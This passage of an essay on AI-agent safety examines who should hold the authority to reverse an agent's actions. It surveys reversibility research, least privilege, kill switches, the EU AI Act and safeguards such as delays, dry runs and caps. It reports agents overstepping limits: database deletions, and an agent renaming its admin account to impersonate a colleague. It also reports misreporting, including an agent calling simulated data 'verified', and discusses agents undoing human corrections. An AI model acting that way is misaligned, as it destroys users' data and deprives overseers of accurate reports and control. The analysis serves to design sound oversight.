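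The design closest to the reversal rule is one of the oldest. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, wanted robots to practise without a person resetting the scene after each attempt. They trained two policies together. One attempts the task, and the other returns the world to a normal starting state. Before the first policy takes an action, the software checks how well the reset policy expects to recover from it:

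*a* may run in *s* only if *Q*_reset(*s*, *a*) > *Q*_min

In the simplest case, *Q*_reset is the estimated probability that the reset will succeed. If it is too low, the agent doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over. This is a learned form of the reversal rule that uses a probability instead of a yes or no. However, the reset is meant to return the agent to a typical starting state, not the exact state before the action.

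In simulation, the method reduced the number of manual resets. A robot arm pushing a puck eventually earned as much reward as one trained in the usual way, with half as many manual resets. A robot running on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as usual and ended with a higher reward. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing the learning. But the agent can learn that a state is dangerous only by getting stuck in it, or in one like it. That is acceptable in a simulation, but an agent that had to lose a few customer databases before learning to avoid doing so would be useless. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block pushed out of reach.

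Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, measure irreversibility without attempting a reset. They record an agent acting at random and train a neural network, *h*, to give higher values to states that tend to come later. The agent walks left as often as right, so *h* stays level as the agent moves around. Vases break but never mend, so *h* jumps when one breaks. The penalty for moving from *s* to *s*′ is *β* · max(*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*), 0). Each vase produced a jump of about the same height, so the total penalty for breaking a hundred vases is about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one, an improvement on relative reachability.

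What *h* learns depends heavily on the recordings, though. Rahaman and colleagues mention kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of a kintsugi workshop, intact pots come after broken ones, so *h* could learn that repair is the irreversible step. For this reason they record an agent acting at random, but such an agent rarely gets far in a complicated world. When they added a clock to the network's input, *h* also began to follow the clock, although the jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. Software contains many kinds of clock, such as timestamps, version numbers and logs that only grow.

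Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate irreversibility from the order of events. They train a classifier to predict which of two events from an agent's experience came first. If the events always occur in one order, the classifier can predict it with near certainty, which suggests that something irreversible lies between them. If they occur equally often in either order, the predicted probability stays near 0.5. The agent can use this estimate to penalize irreversible actions while it explores, or to block actions whose estimated irreversibility exceeds a threshold. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that this is useful because judging reversibility normally requires knowing an environment's physics, which a learning agent does not.

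An estimate based on the order of events doesn't account for who reversed an action. Suppose a company trained such a classifier on its account logs. If administrators unlock most accounts by the afternoon, the classifier would label locking as reversible, even for an agent that cannot unlock accounts. If nobody ever unlocks them, it would label locking as permanent, even if the agent has permission to unlock them. Logs of everyone's actions therefore suit the policy of allowing only reversible actions better than they suit the reversal rule, which would need a record of what the agent itself can reverse.

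Later work keeps the basic idea but changes how agents use it. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise when the agent is already in an irreversible state, so that it can call for outside help. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for judging reversibility over a fixed period and applying the same threshold everywhere. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to an earlier state, and adds an explicit rollback. Research continues with *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must learn without resets, but it is still about reinforcement learning.

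### Counting other people's ability to act

These measures mostly leave open whose options matter. An administrator can unlock the account, but the customer has still lost access, and it makes no difference to the customer which employee or program can restore it.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticise relative reachability and AUP for considering only the acting agent's own future abilities. They reward the agent partly for how well others can do afterwards. In simplified form:

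total reward = *α*₁ · (the agent's own reward) + *α*₂ · (the reward others can expect)

The caring coefficients are *α*₁ and *α*₂. In one experiment, two agents must each make a box in a factory with only one key. Every step reduces an agent's reward by 1. If the first agent takes the key when it leaves, the second can't finish its box.

| Weight on the second agent (*α*₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
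|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Waits and lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so it will return the key even if it gives the second agent's loss very little weight. A penalty for reducing the first agent's own options would not count that loss if the first agent no longer needs the factory.

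For a locked account, this approach gives the correct answer, which relative reachability did not when it left out the administrator. The harm depends on how long the customer is shut out. If an administrator unlocks accounts as fast as the agent could, letting the agent unlock them too makes no difference to the customer.

Too large a weight can also cause problems. In another example, one agent's route to an exit crosses a second agent's garden. With a small weight on the gardener, the first agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too. Adding up rewards also allows an agent to harm one person if it helps another enough. Alamdari and colleagues offer variants that focus on the worst-off agent or give no credit for improvements, though they concede that giving no credit for improvements may still let an agent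 offset harm with good deeds.

Their main difficulty is that the agent needs to know what others value and what they will be able to do. Alamdari and colleagues assume that it could learn this from observation, simulations or crowdsourcing, but they leave open how to do so realistically. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent imagine itself in the other's place. This works only if the two want similar things, which may not be true of a fraud-detection agent and a customer. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), a follow-up to Alamdari and colleagues' work, proposes their approach for AI agents more generally.

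### What has reached language-model agents

Nobody appears to have calculated relative reachability, or AUP's original penalty, for a language-model agent using real tools. One obstacle is the amount of computation. Krakovna and colleagues compare all pairs of states and say the exact measure is impractical beyond grid worlds. A company with 1,000 accounts, each either active or locked, already has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. The stepwise baseline also needs a simulator that can show what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and few companies have one for their own systems. These penalties also shape an agent during training, whereas most companies that deploy agents use a model someone else trained.

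The method most closely derived from AUP avoids these obstacles by no longer measuring reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the *Q*-values with scores from other language models, called overseers. For each action an agent proposes, the software adds up how far each overseer's score for that action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. It then chooses the action with the best balance of usefulness and penalty. The method needs no retraining.

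The software also adjusts *λ* as it goes:

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* · (loss − target)

The loss is 1 after a violation and 0 after a clean step, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games with ethical choices, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. In one game, the unrestricted player committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and scored 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the score to 49.0. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2% and the score to 39.5.

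The method controls an average, so it is a poor fit for actions nobody can undo. In these games *η* was 0.1, so with a 5% target one violation raises *λ* by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005. After 19 clean steps the software is as permissive as before. That is reasonable for small lies in a game, but if the violation is the deletion of a company's only database, the extra caution comes too late. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. It also requires a baseline action known to be safe.

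*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) applies a side-effect penalty to language-model agents that do one another favours while working on code. Some favours can damage the work of a team that isn't present. Penalising that damage cut the share of such favours that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. The penalty is closer to *Be Considerate* than to relative reachability, because it penalises harm to a known party. The experiment did not measure whether the damage could be repaired.

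Most recent work on language-model agents relies on labels. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) observe in *Small agents should know what their tools do* that researchers have mostly considered side effects when evaluating these agents. Their own study addresses side effects in training instead. Every tool in their simulated office is labelled as one that computes, reads, writes or is destructive, where "destructive" means that its effect cannot be undone. Small models learned to ask for confirmation before using the destructive tools they had trained with, but did so much less often with unfamiliar ones. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little.

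*POLAR* comes closer to a graded measure. Its software scores each possible recovery step from 0 to 1, based on relations between tools that someone has declared in advance. A true inverse keeps its full weight, a compensating action loses a share for what it fails to restore, and an effect on the outside world scores 0. If cancelling a flight has a full weight of 1 and a declared loss of 0.15, it scores 0.85. The score comes from a person's judgement of the tool, whereas relative reachability would calculate it from the states the agent can still reach.

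For comparison, *POLAR* also tests a language model as a critic, which must answer with one word, "reversible" or "irreversible". The critic receives the tool's name and arguments, but its instructions do not mention who would reverse the action.

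## Should the agent itself hold the authority to reverse?

The side-effect penalties of Krakovna and Turner make locking an account several times cheaper for an agent that can also unlock it. The reversal rule rests on a similar intuition. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Agents make mistakes.
2. The agent is often the first to see that it has made one.
3. The sooner someone reverses a mistake, the less harm it does.

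If all three are true, an agent that can take an action should also be able to reverse it.

The customer locked out on a Friday evening is a good example of this argument. The proof of identity reaches the agent after ten minutes. If the agent can unlock the account, the customer is locked out for ten minutes. If the ticket waits from six on Friday until an administrator starts work at nine on Monday, the customer is locked out for 63 hours.

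But these premises only justify giving the agent permission to reverse its own locks. The rule also forbids the agent to lock anything until it has that permission, which is justified only if nobody else can reverse a mistake soon enough. If a night desk answers tickets within 15 minutes, a customer locked out by mistake waits about that long, whereas a ban on locking would let through every fraud that the agent could have stopped.

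### Do agents notice their mistakes?

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is weaker, because an agent can have the evidence of its mistake and still do nothing.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. Claude, an AI model, read each run in full and recorded where the error began, whether anything contradicted it, and how the agents responded. In 68 runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

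Agents also failed to repair problems they noticed. The erring agent or its coordinator flagged something wrong in 17 runs. Counting every kind of response, the agents tried to correct the error in 34 runs but never fully removed it. They typically changed their next step but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

The same paper describes an agent that was logged in to a company's chat system as an administrator and needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The renaming would have passed the reversal rule, since an administrator who can change a name can presumably change it back, but the agent never did.

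These figures exaggerate the problem because the sample contains only failed runs, and an agent that catches and repairs a mistake often goes on to succeed. The runs also come from collections published in 2025, so the models are well behind current ones, and no human checked Claude's labels. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses labels that people verified, in three kinds of work, and reports much the same pattern, in which an agent seldom recovers after its first mistake and rarely even detects it.

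One objection to the rule is that the agent decides whether to undo a mistake using the same judgement that led to it. How serious this is depends on whether the agent gets new information after the mistake. The support agent locked the account because it misread an alert, and then a customer sent proof of identity. An agent that deletes the wrong folder also gets new information if the next program returns an error. But if nothing seems to have gone wrong, the agent has no more reason to undo the deletion than it had to hesitate beforehand.

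Undoing an action may also fail to help if the agent still holds the false belief behind it. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. But in 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so an agent restored to an earlier point would probably have made the same mistake again. *AgentRewind* (2026) tries to address this by restoring the agent's context and working environment together and keeping a memory of the earlier attempt. This helps when the agent already knows that something went wrong.

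The second premise therefore holds best where the agent quickly learns of its errors from the outside world, as in customer support. An agent that wrongly deletes an old backup may not find out for months, until someone needs it.

### What if the first action was right?

PocketOS supports the third premise, because most of the harm came from the two days that it waited for its database.

However, the premise is about mistakes, while a right to reverse covers correct actions too. A support agent that can unlock wrongly locked customers can also unlock fraudsters. Suppose that in a month it makes *m* wrong locks and *k* right ones. Let *q* be the share of wrong locks that it notices in time and *v* the value of correcting one early. Let *x* be the share of right locks that it wrongly reverses and *L* the loss each time. Giving the agent the right to unlock is worthwhile only if:

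*m* · *q* · *v* > *k* · *x* · *L*

Suppose the agent locks 100 accounts, 10 of them wrongly, and notices half of its mistakes. If a weekend's access is worth $50 to a customer, letting the agent unlock accounts saves 10 × 0.5 × $50 = $250. But fraudsters may fool it into unlocking some fraction *x* of the 90 accounts it locked rightly. If each of those costs the company $2,000, the losses are 90 × $2,000 × *x*, which exceeds $250 once *x* passes 0.14%, or about one rightful lock in 720. Fraudsters would also try harder once they learned that the agent could unlock accounts, so *x* would rise above the rate the company measured in testing.

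By contrast, even an agent that rarely notices its mistakes should have the authority to recover deleted files. Recovering a file that should have stayed deleted usually just uses a little storage, so *L* is close to zero. The exceptions are files that someone deleted for a reason, such as a customer's request to erase personal data.

The case for giving an agent the authority to reverse depends less on how often it errs than on how much harm a wrong reversal would do. The reversal rule does not account for that harm.

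### Undoing other people's work

Some services bundle the permission to undo an action with the permission to do irreversible damage. In S3, for example, the permission that lets an agent remove delete markers also lets it destroy old versions. If the service offers no narrower permission, someone other than the agent should do the restoring.

An agent's undo can also reverse what other people and agents have done. Zheng and colleagues list a complaint from users of the code editor Cursor that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents. Reversing a human correction is more serious. Suppose an agent unlocks an account and an administrator locks it again. If the agent treats the loss of its change as a fault to repair, it may unlock the account once more, even if it isn't trying to resist people.

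A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, interruptibility, requires that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Giving an agent a general right to restore any earlier state would violate this principle, because the agent could use that right to undo a human's intervention.

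A narrower right to undo could satisfy it, one that lets the agent reverse only its own action, and only if nobody has changed anything since. Checking for later changes protected a colleague's edits in the file tests described earlier, and it would protect the administrator's correction here.

The check has to cover more than the visible status. Suppose the agent locks an account, and an administrator unlocks it but later locks it again after a call from the police. The account is locked, just as the agent left it, so a check on the status alone would let the agent unlock it. Programmers call this the ABA problem and usually solve it with a version number that goes up with every change. If the agent's lock was version 7 and the account is now at version 9, the undo fails.

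Zheng and colleagues also found that rewinding the agent itself can restore a one-time approval it has already used and erase its memory of using it. If a manager had approved deleting one customer's data, the agent could then reuse that approval to delete another customer's. The service that accepts the approval can prevent this by keeping its own list of used approvals. In their small test, a service with such a list refused every reuse. The list works because neither the agent nor the person rewinding it can roll it back.

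### Least privilege

Two old principles of computer security seem to count against the reversal rule. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out both in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), excerpted for a university course in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017). The first is least privilege: every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. If the job is to lock suspicious accounts, the agent does not need permission to unlock any.

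A defender of the reversal rule can reply that the agent's job includes correcting its own mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder give this some support. Their main reason for least privilege was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, which a right to restore also does. Whether least privilege permits that right therefore depends on how the company describes the job.

In practice, job descriptions tend not to mention undoing the work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested software that reads a task's description and grants only the permissions the task needs. The decision is made outside the agent, so the agent's own reasoning cannot expand its access. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk. Compared with giving every agent every permission, limits based on the agent's department removed 27.9% of the exposure.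 Adding a model that predicts what each task needs raised this to 84.4%. The test covered 100 tasks at an invented company.

That is a large gain, but it creates a problem for the reversal rule, because careful scoping would tend to produce permission to act without permission to undo. A request to delete test files older than 30 days does not include restoring any, so a model that has learned to grant the minimum would have no reason to grant the right to restore. Noyan's figures would not reveal this. The measure of exposure counts every removed permission as an improvement, even one that the agent needed. Noyan also reports a separate measure of shortages, in which 21% of tasks lacked at least one required permission, about twice the limit that Noyan had set for practical use. But the right to restore matters only after a mistake, and a deletion task can finish without it, so its absence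 would not count as a shortage either.

A company can meet both demands by giving the agent authority to reverse an action only when it has a reason to use it. Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege for agents as changing with the task, with explicit authorisation for any extra access. A support agent could start with only the right to lock accounts. When a customer sends proof of identity, the agent would request ten minutes' permission to unlock that account, and a system outside the agent would check the proof before granting it. This arrangement would fail the reversal rule as stated, though, because the agent cannot unlock the account without someone else's agreement.

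### When permissions combine

Least privilege limits each agent's permissions separately. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that this misses what agents can do together, because one agent may influence another that holds more powerful permissions. Parisel's "least autonomy" therefore limits everything an agent can reach, directly or through agents it can influence.

The theory measures how widely an agent's powers are spread across a company. It arranges the company's systems in a tree, with divisions near the top, teams below them and individual resources at the bottom. For two actions on different resources, the distance is:

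*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* · 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for their sensitivity. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. The company limits the distance between any two actions within an agent's reach.

The formula can be both useful and misleading when applied to reversal authority. Locking and unlocking an account concern the same resource, so adding the right to unlock never increases the agent's spread. Adding the right to restore a database from a backup can increase it a lot. If the database and the backup belong to the same team, at depth 3, and *F* is 1.75, the distance is 1.75/128, or about 0.014. If they belong to different divisions whose smallest common unit is at depth 1, the distance is 1.75/8, or about 0.22, 16 times as much. A low maximum would therefore keep an agent that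 works on the database away from backups in another division. That separation would have helped at DataTalks.Club, where one command removed both the database and its snapshots.

The measure misleadingly puts recovering a deleted vault and purging it at the same distance from deleting it, because all three actions concern the same vault. Parisel acknowledges that the distance ignores the type of operation, so a read and a destructive delete on one resource are at distance zero. A company can use the measure to spot an undo right that reaches too far, but not to distinguish a right to restore from a right to destroy. The measure also leaves out time, including delays in revoking access, so it cannot account for an undo window. Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and does not test it on a real one.

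### Two keys for the dangerous direction

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs only one, because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or betrayal is enough to open it. Bank deposit boxes work this way. Separation of duties applies the same idea to a process by giving its steps to different people.

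To protect a file, a company should require two parties for its final destruction and let either of them restore it. Azure can work like this when one role may delete and recover a vault and a different role may purge it. If an agent can delete a file alone and only an administrator can restore it, the second party is needed only for the repair, not for the deletion.

Unlocking a locked account is more dangerous than locking it because it exposes the customer's money, so unlocking should require a second approval. The same reasoning supports letting an agent recover files but not reopen accounts, whereas the reversal rule treats the two cases alike.

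### Asymmetries that people want

This is why the best counterexamples to the reversal rule are protective actions. Anyone on a factory floor may press the emergency stop, because a needless stop only interrupts production, while a worker may lose a hand if nobody stops the machine in time. Only a few people may reset the stop, because whoever restarts the machine must know that nobody is still inside it.

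Suppose a company lets an agent freeze a suspect payment but not release it. Under the reversal rule, the company must either take away the right to freeze or add the right to release. Either change makes the company less safe, because an agent that can't freeze payments can't stop fraudulent ones, and a thief could trick an agent that can release payments into releasing a frozen one.

An agent that gives up its own credentials is an even clearer case. Suppose an agent finds a powerful key on a machine, as the PocketOS agent did, and can revoke it. Revoking the key would protect nobody if the agent could restore it at will. The same goes for shutting an agent down. Bengio and colleagues describe IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, which responds to a misbehaving agent first by slowing its tool calls, then by cutting off sensitive resources, and finally with a kill switch from which the agent cannot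 recover. A monitoring agent allowed to use this switch should not also need the power to restart the agent it stopped.

No action is protective in every setting, which makes it hard to exempt protective actions from the rule. Freezing a suspicious transfer protects a customer, but freezing a payroll run leaves a company's staff unpaid over a weekend. An attacker who tricks an agent into locking out 10,000 customers has shut down the business without stealing a password. Stopping a database migration partway may leave the data in a worse state than letting it finish.

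These risks are reasons to limit the agent's right to freeze, which a company can do without letting the agent release anything. It can cap the number of accounts the agent may lock in an hour and alert a person when the agent reaches the cap. It can also make freezes expire, but it has to decide which error it would rather make when nobody reviews a freeze in time. If a payment freeze lapses after 24 hours unless a person confirms it, a mistaken freeze delays the payment by at most a day, but a thief gets the money if nobody looks in time. If the freeze lasts until a person lifts it, the thief gets nothing, but an innocent customer may wait all weekend.

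### Three possible holders

Besides the agent, the obvious candidates for the authority to reverse an action are the person or company the agent works for and the platform that carries out its actions.

| Holder | Speed | Independence from the mistake | Risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Seconds, if it notices | Low, because the same model judges both actions | High if a wrong reversal does harm, low if it only brings data back |
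| Its human principal | Minutes with an alert and someone on duty, days without | High, unless the person relies on the agent's account of events | Moderate, since people can be tricked and often hold broad rights |
| The platform | Seconds with a built-in undo, a day or more through support staff | High, but staff may not know what the customer wanted | Low for any one customer, but a breach could affect all of them |

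An agent can reverse its own error faster than its human principal can, but only if it notices the error. The principal is slower but more likely to see what the agent has overlooked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives some support for using a separate judge. According to Claude's labels, a judge reading the evidence that the agents had ignored could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 failed runs. Nobody reran the tasks with such a judge, so this is an estimate of how many errors were visible, and a real judge would miss some of them.

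A second agent could be that judge, but it may be less independent than it looks. If it knows only what the first agent tells it, it is likely to repeat the first agent's mistake. Parisel treats any direct communication between two agents as a possible influence in both directions, because returned results can carry hidden instructions. The theory flags an approving agent that the requesting agent can influence if their combined reach exceeds a threshold. It separately flags any agent that approves its own access. A judge of reversals should therefore read the account log and the customer's message directly.

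Of the three, only the platform can offer a copy beyond the customer's reach. Such a copy saved the data at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, but the chance that support staff will look for one is a poor reason to let an agent delete things. An undo built into the service is much better. Bengio and colleagues mention a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which would group an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them all at once. This could help where no single action looks like the mistake.

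Bengio and colleagues make whoever controls the environment an agent runs in responsible for reversing the agent's effects. That may be the company that deploys the agent, the platform or both. Shared control is the difficult case. PocketOS controlled the machine and the token, Railway controlled the storage and the off-site copies, and they had not agreed in advance who would restore what. The companion report gathers recommendations from developers and governments. Its contributors call the findings exploratory, and their agreement is not evidence that the measures work.

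A company can split the authority to reverse, so that one party notices the mistake and another reverses it. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that thinks it has gone wrong can call a rollback tool, but the call contains only a reason and cannot itself change the environment. After the rollback, the agent keeps a lesson about what went wrong. A support agent could likewise send an unlock request with the customer's proof attached, and software that the agent cannot alter would check the proof and restore access. This is nearly as fast as letting the agent unlock the account, and a thief would have to fool both the agent and the check. But an agent that doesn't notice its mistake won't send a request, so people also need a way to start the reversal.

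Research offers little help in choosing between these arrangements. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms that undo outside effects, such as a payment or a deletion, were rarer still. The comparison above therefore rests mostly on a few incidents and on reasoning about incentives and access.

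### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives a power of reversal to people. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, whoever oversees a high-risk AI system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", where that is appropriate and proportionate. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system and halt it in a safe state. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the company that uses it.

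Article 14 allows the agent to reverse its own actions as well, so it neither adopts the reversal rule nor forbids it. But it doesn't allow the agent to be the only one with that authority. It also covers only the system's output, not the consequences. If a high-risk system wrongly refuses someone a loan, an overseer can reverse the refusal, but not the loss of a house the applicant could have bought that week. A company that wants reversals to come in time has to arrange that separately.

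When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check comes before the action because apologizing to someone wrongly stopped or questioned reverses very little.

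The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028. Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then, because being able to delete a database doesn't by itself make an ordinary coding assistant high-risk.

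### A conditional rule

The reversal rule is right that someone must be able to correct an agent's mistakes in time, but it goes wrong in insisting that this someone is always the agent. A better rule has three conditions. For an agent *g* to do *a* in state *s*:

1. *R*(*p*, *a*, *s*) must hold for some reliable principal *p*.
2. The undo window must be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake plus the time it takes to reverse it.
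3. *g* may itself be *p* only if the right to reverse gives it no new way to destroy something or to remove a protection.

"Reliable" in the first condition means that *p* has agreed to do the reversal and has shown that it works. An administrator who has restored last week's backup as a test qualifies, but a hosting company that may have a copy somewhere does not, even if it later turns out to have one. An agent also fails this condition if its only evidence is its own belief that it can restore the data. Replit's agent wrongly thought a recoverable database was lost, which was a harmless error about rollback. The opposite error would lead an agent to delete something it wrongly believed it could restore.

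The second condition depends on the customer as much as on the platform. Railway's 48 hours are enough for a company with staff on duty every day. But if a company closes at six on Friday and opens at nine on Monday, a volume deleted at closing time is permanently lost on Sunday evening, 15 hours before anyone looks. The company can fix this with a longer window or an alert that wakes somebody up. It should plan for the longest it is likely to take to notice a mistake, because a window based on an average of one day is too short if one mistake in ten takes a week to find.

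The third condition determines only who should hold the authority to reverse an action, not whether the agent may take it. An agent that deletes Azure vaults should have the `recover` permission but not `purge`, and someone else must be ready to reassign the roles lost in the deletion. An agent that locks accounts on suspicion of fraud should leave unlocking them to an administrator, or to software that checks the customer's identity independently. An agent may freeze a payment that only the fraud team can release, provided the team will look at it before the delay does serious harm. It may also give up a credential that only an administrator can reissue.

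The last three of these permissions would fail the original reversal rule, but all four would pass "allow only reversible actions", even if the administrator were away for a month and the vault had seven days left.

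## How should agents be held back from actions that nobody can undo?

The conditional rule works only if a reliable principal can restore the earlier state. Nobody can do that once a customer has read an email or a company has erased its last copy of someone's data. Companies still want agents to send emails, pay suppliers and erase old records, so banning every irreversible action would be expensive. Companies can instead spend a little time or money to find out whether an action is a mistake before the agent takes it.

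### When is it worth waiting?

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered when to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They showed that a good average outcome is not enough to justify development if the decision-maker will know more later, because developing now removes the chance to use that knowledge. That loss matters even to someone who is indifferent to risk.

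Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give a numerical example of a similar problem in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, but next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building today is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773. The firm gains by waiting because it avoids building if the price falls. If it could sell the factory back at full price, it would do better to build today.

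Waiting therefore helps only if new information can arrive in the meantime and change the decision. Holding an email for an hour achieves nothing if nobody looks at it in that time.

Sometimes waiting causes harm that nobody can undo, as when a thief empties an account while the agent waits to lock it. Avoiding irreversible harm is then a reason to act at once.

### Check first, or act and undo?

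Suppose an agent's action gains a company 10 if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. The company could check each action first, which costs 1, stops 90% of mistakes and never stops a correct action. Or it could let the agent act and then try to undo the mistakes, which costs 5 per attempt and works 90% of the time.

Act at once: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

Check first: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 8.0

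Act, then undo mistakes: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100) ≈ 8.8

Undoing is better because the company has to do it only after a mistake, while it has to run the check every time. But the check is better if the undo works less than about 74% of the time. Real undo procedures can easily fall below that, because they work only if somebody notices the mistake. If people notice 80% of mistakes in time and the undo command repairs 90% of those, the procedure repairs only 72% of all mistakes.

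The size of the loss also matters:

| Policy | Value if a mistake costs 100 | Value if a mistake costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Act at once | 4.5 | −40.5 |
| Check first | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Act, then undo mistakes | 8.8 | 4.3 |
| Check first, and undo the mistakes that get through | 8.4 | 8.0 |

A company with a good way to undo mistakes would waste money by adding the check when a mistake costs 100, but it should pay for both when a mistake costs 1,000.

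If nobody can undo an action, the only safeguard is the check before it. Once a mistake costs more than 1,700, acting after this check is worth less than doing nothing, so the company should either find a better check or not take the action. When each mistake costs 100, a check that costs 1 is worth having only if it catches more than 20% of mistakes.

These are averages, so a company can rely on them if it takes the action thousands of times and can absorb an occasional loss, but a clinic with only one set of patient records can't.

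### Delays, previews and small first steps

A delay gives people time to cancel an irreversible action. If an agent's outgoing emails wait in a queue for ten minutes, anyone who spots a wrong delivery date in that time can delete the message before it reaches the customer. Railway's soft delete and the KMS waiting period also leave time to cancel, but they take the volume or key out of use immediately, whereas a queued email has no effect until it is sent.

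While an irreversible action is delayed, someone has to receive an alert and have the right to cancel it, and the agent must not be able to empty the queue of pending actions early. The delay should also last long enough for a mistake to show. If a company switches off an old database and deletes it a day later, it may not discover in time that a program needs the database at the end of each month. Waiting 35 days would reveal this because the wait would include a month-end.

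A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. Terraform, for example, can list everything that its `destroy` command would remove. At DataTalks.Club that list would have included the production database, even though the command was meant to remove only duplicates. In a database, a program can delete rows inside a transaction, count them and roll back. If the agent expected to delete 12 rows and the count is 12,000, something is wrong with the command.

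The system may change between the preview and the action, so the software should run only the plan that somebody reviewed, and only if nothing relevant has changed since. Terraform, for example, can save a plan and won't apply it if the state file has since changed. Even a preview that shows an email's text and address can't show whether the recipient ought to have the information.

Small first steps help when an action has many parts. An agent that has to email 10,000 customers can start with ten, but somebody has to check the results before it continues. If every message contains the same error, it will show up in the first ten, and the company will have to apologise to only ten people. A small batch is much less likely to include an error that affects only some messages. If 5% of the messages are wrong at random, a batch of ten has only a 40% chance of including a wrong one, and it takes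 about 60 messages to raise that chance to 95%.

A company can't split the deletion of a single database this way, but it can often start with a weaker action. For example, AWS advises disabling a key before deleting it.

### Spending caps

A cap limits the damage even if every check fails. Suppose a support agent may refund up to $200 per customer and $2,000 a day. If it misunderstands the refund policy, the company loses at most $2,000 before someone can review the day's payments. The cap has to cover the total, because an agent could otherwise split one large refund into many small ones. Software outside the agent has to enforce the cap.

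An untested proposal from Parkinson and colleagues would give each agent a budget for authority. An agent starts with few permissions, and any others use up its budget for as long as it holds them. In their example, permission to read has a weight of 1, permission to write 3 and permission to administer 9. Permissions use up the budget faster as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out in one session. The budget refills over time, and when it runs out, the agent returns to its starting permissions until the owner agrees to more.

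A budget that is used up by the minute limits how long an agent holds dangerous permissions, but it is a poor way to limit irreversible damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which would use 1.35 units at a rate of 9 a minute. Parkinson and colleagues would handle such cases separately by letting the organisation forbid an operation outright. They also describe *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), which deducts an amount for each effect based on the loss that would remain after recovery. That is closer to what a company needs, though someone still has to estimate the loss. No budget helps much when one permitted action could destroy the only copy of something valuable.

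### Approval of the exact action

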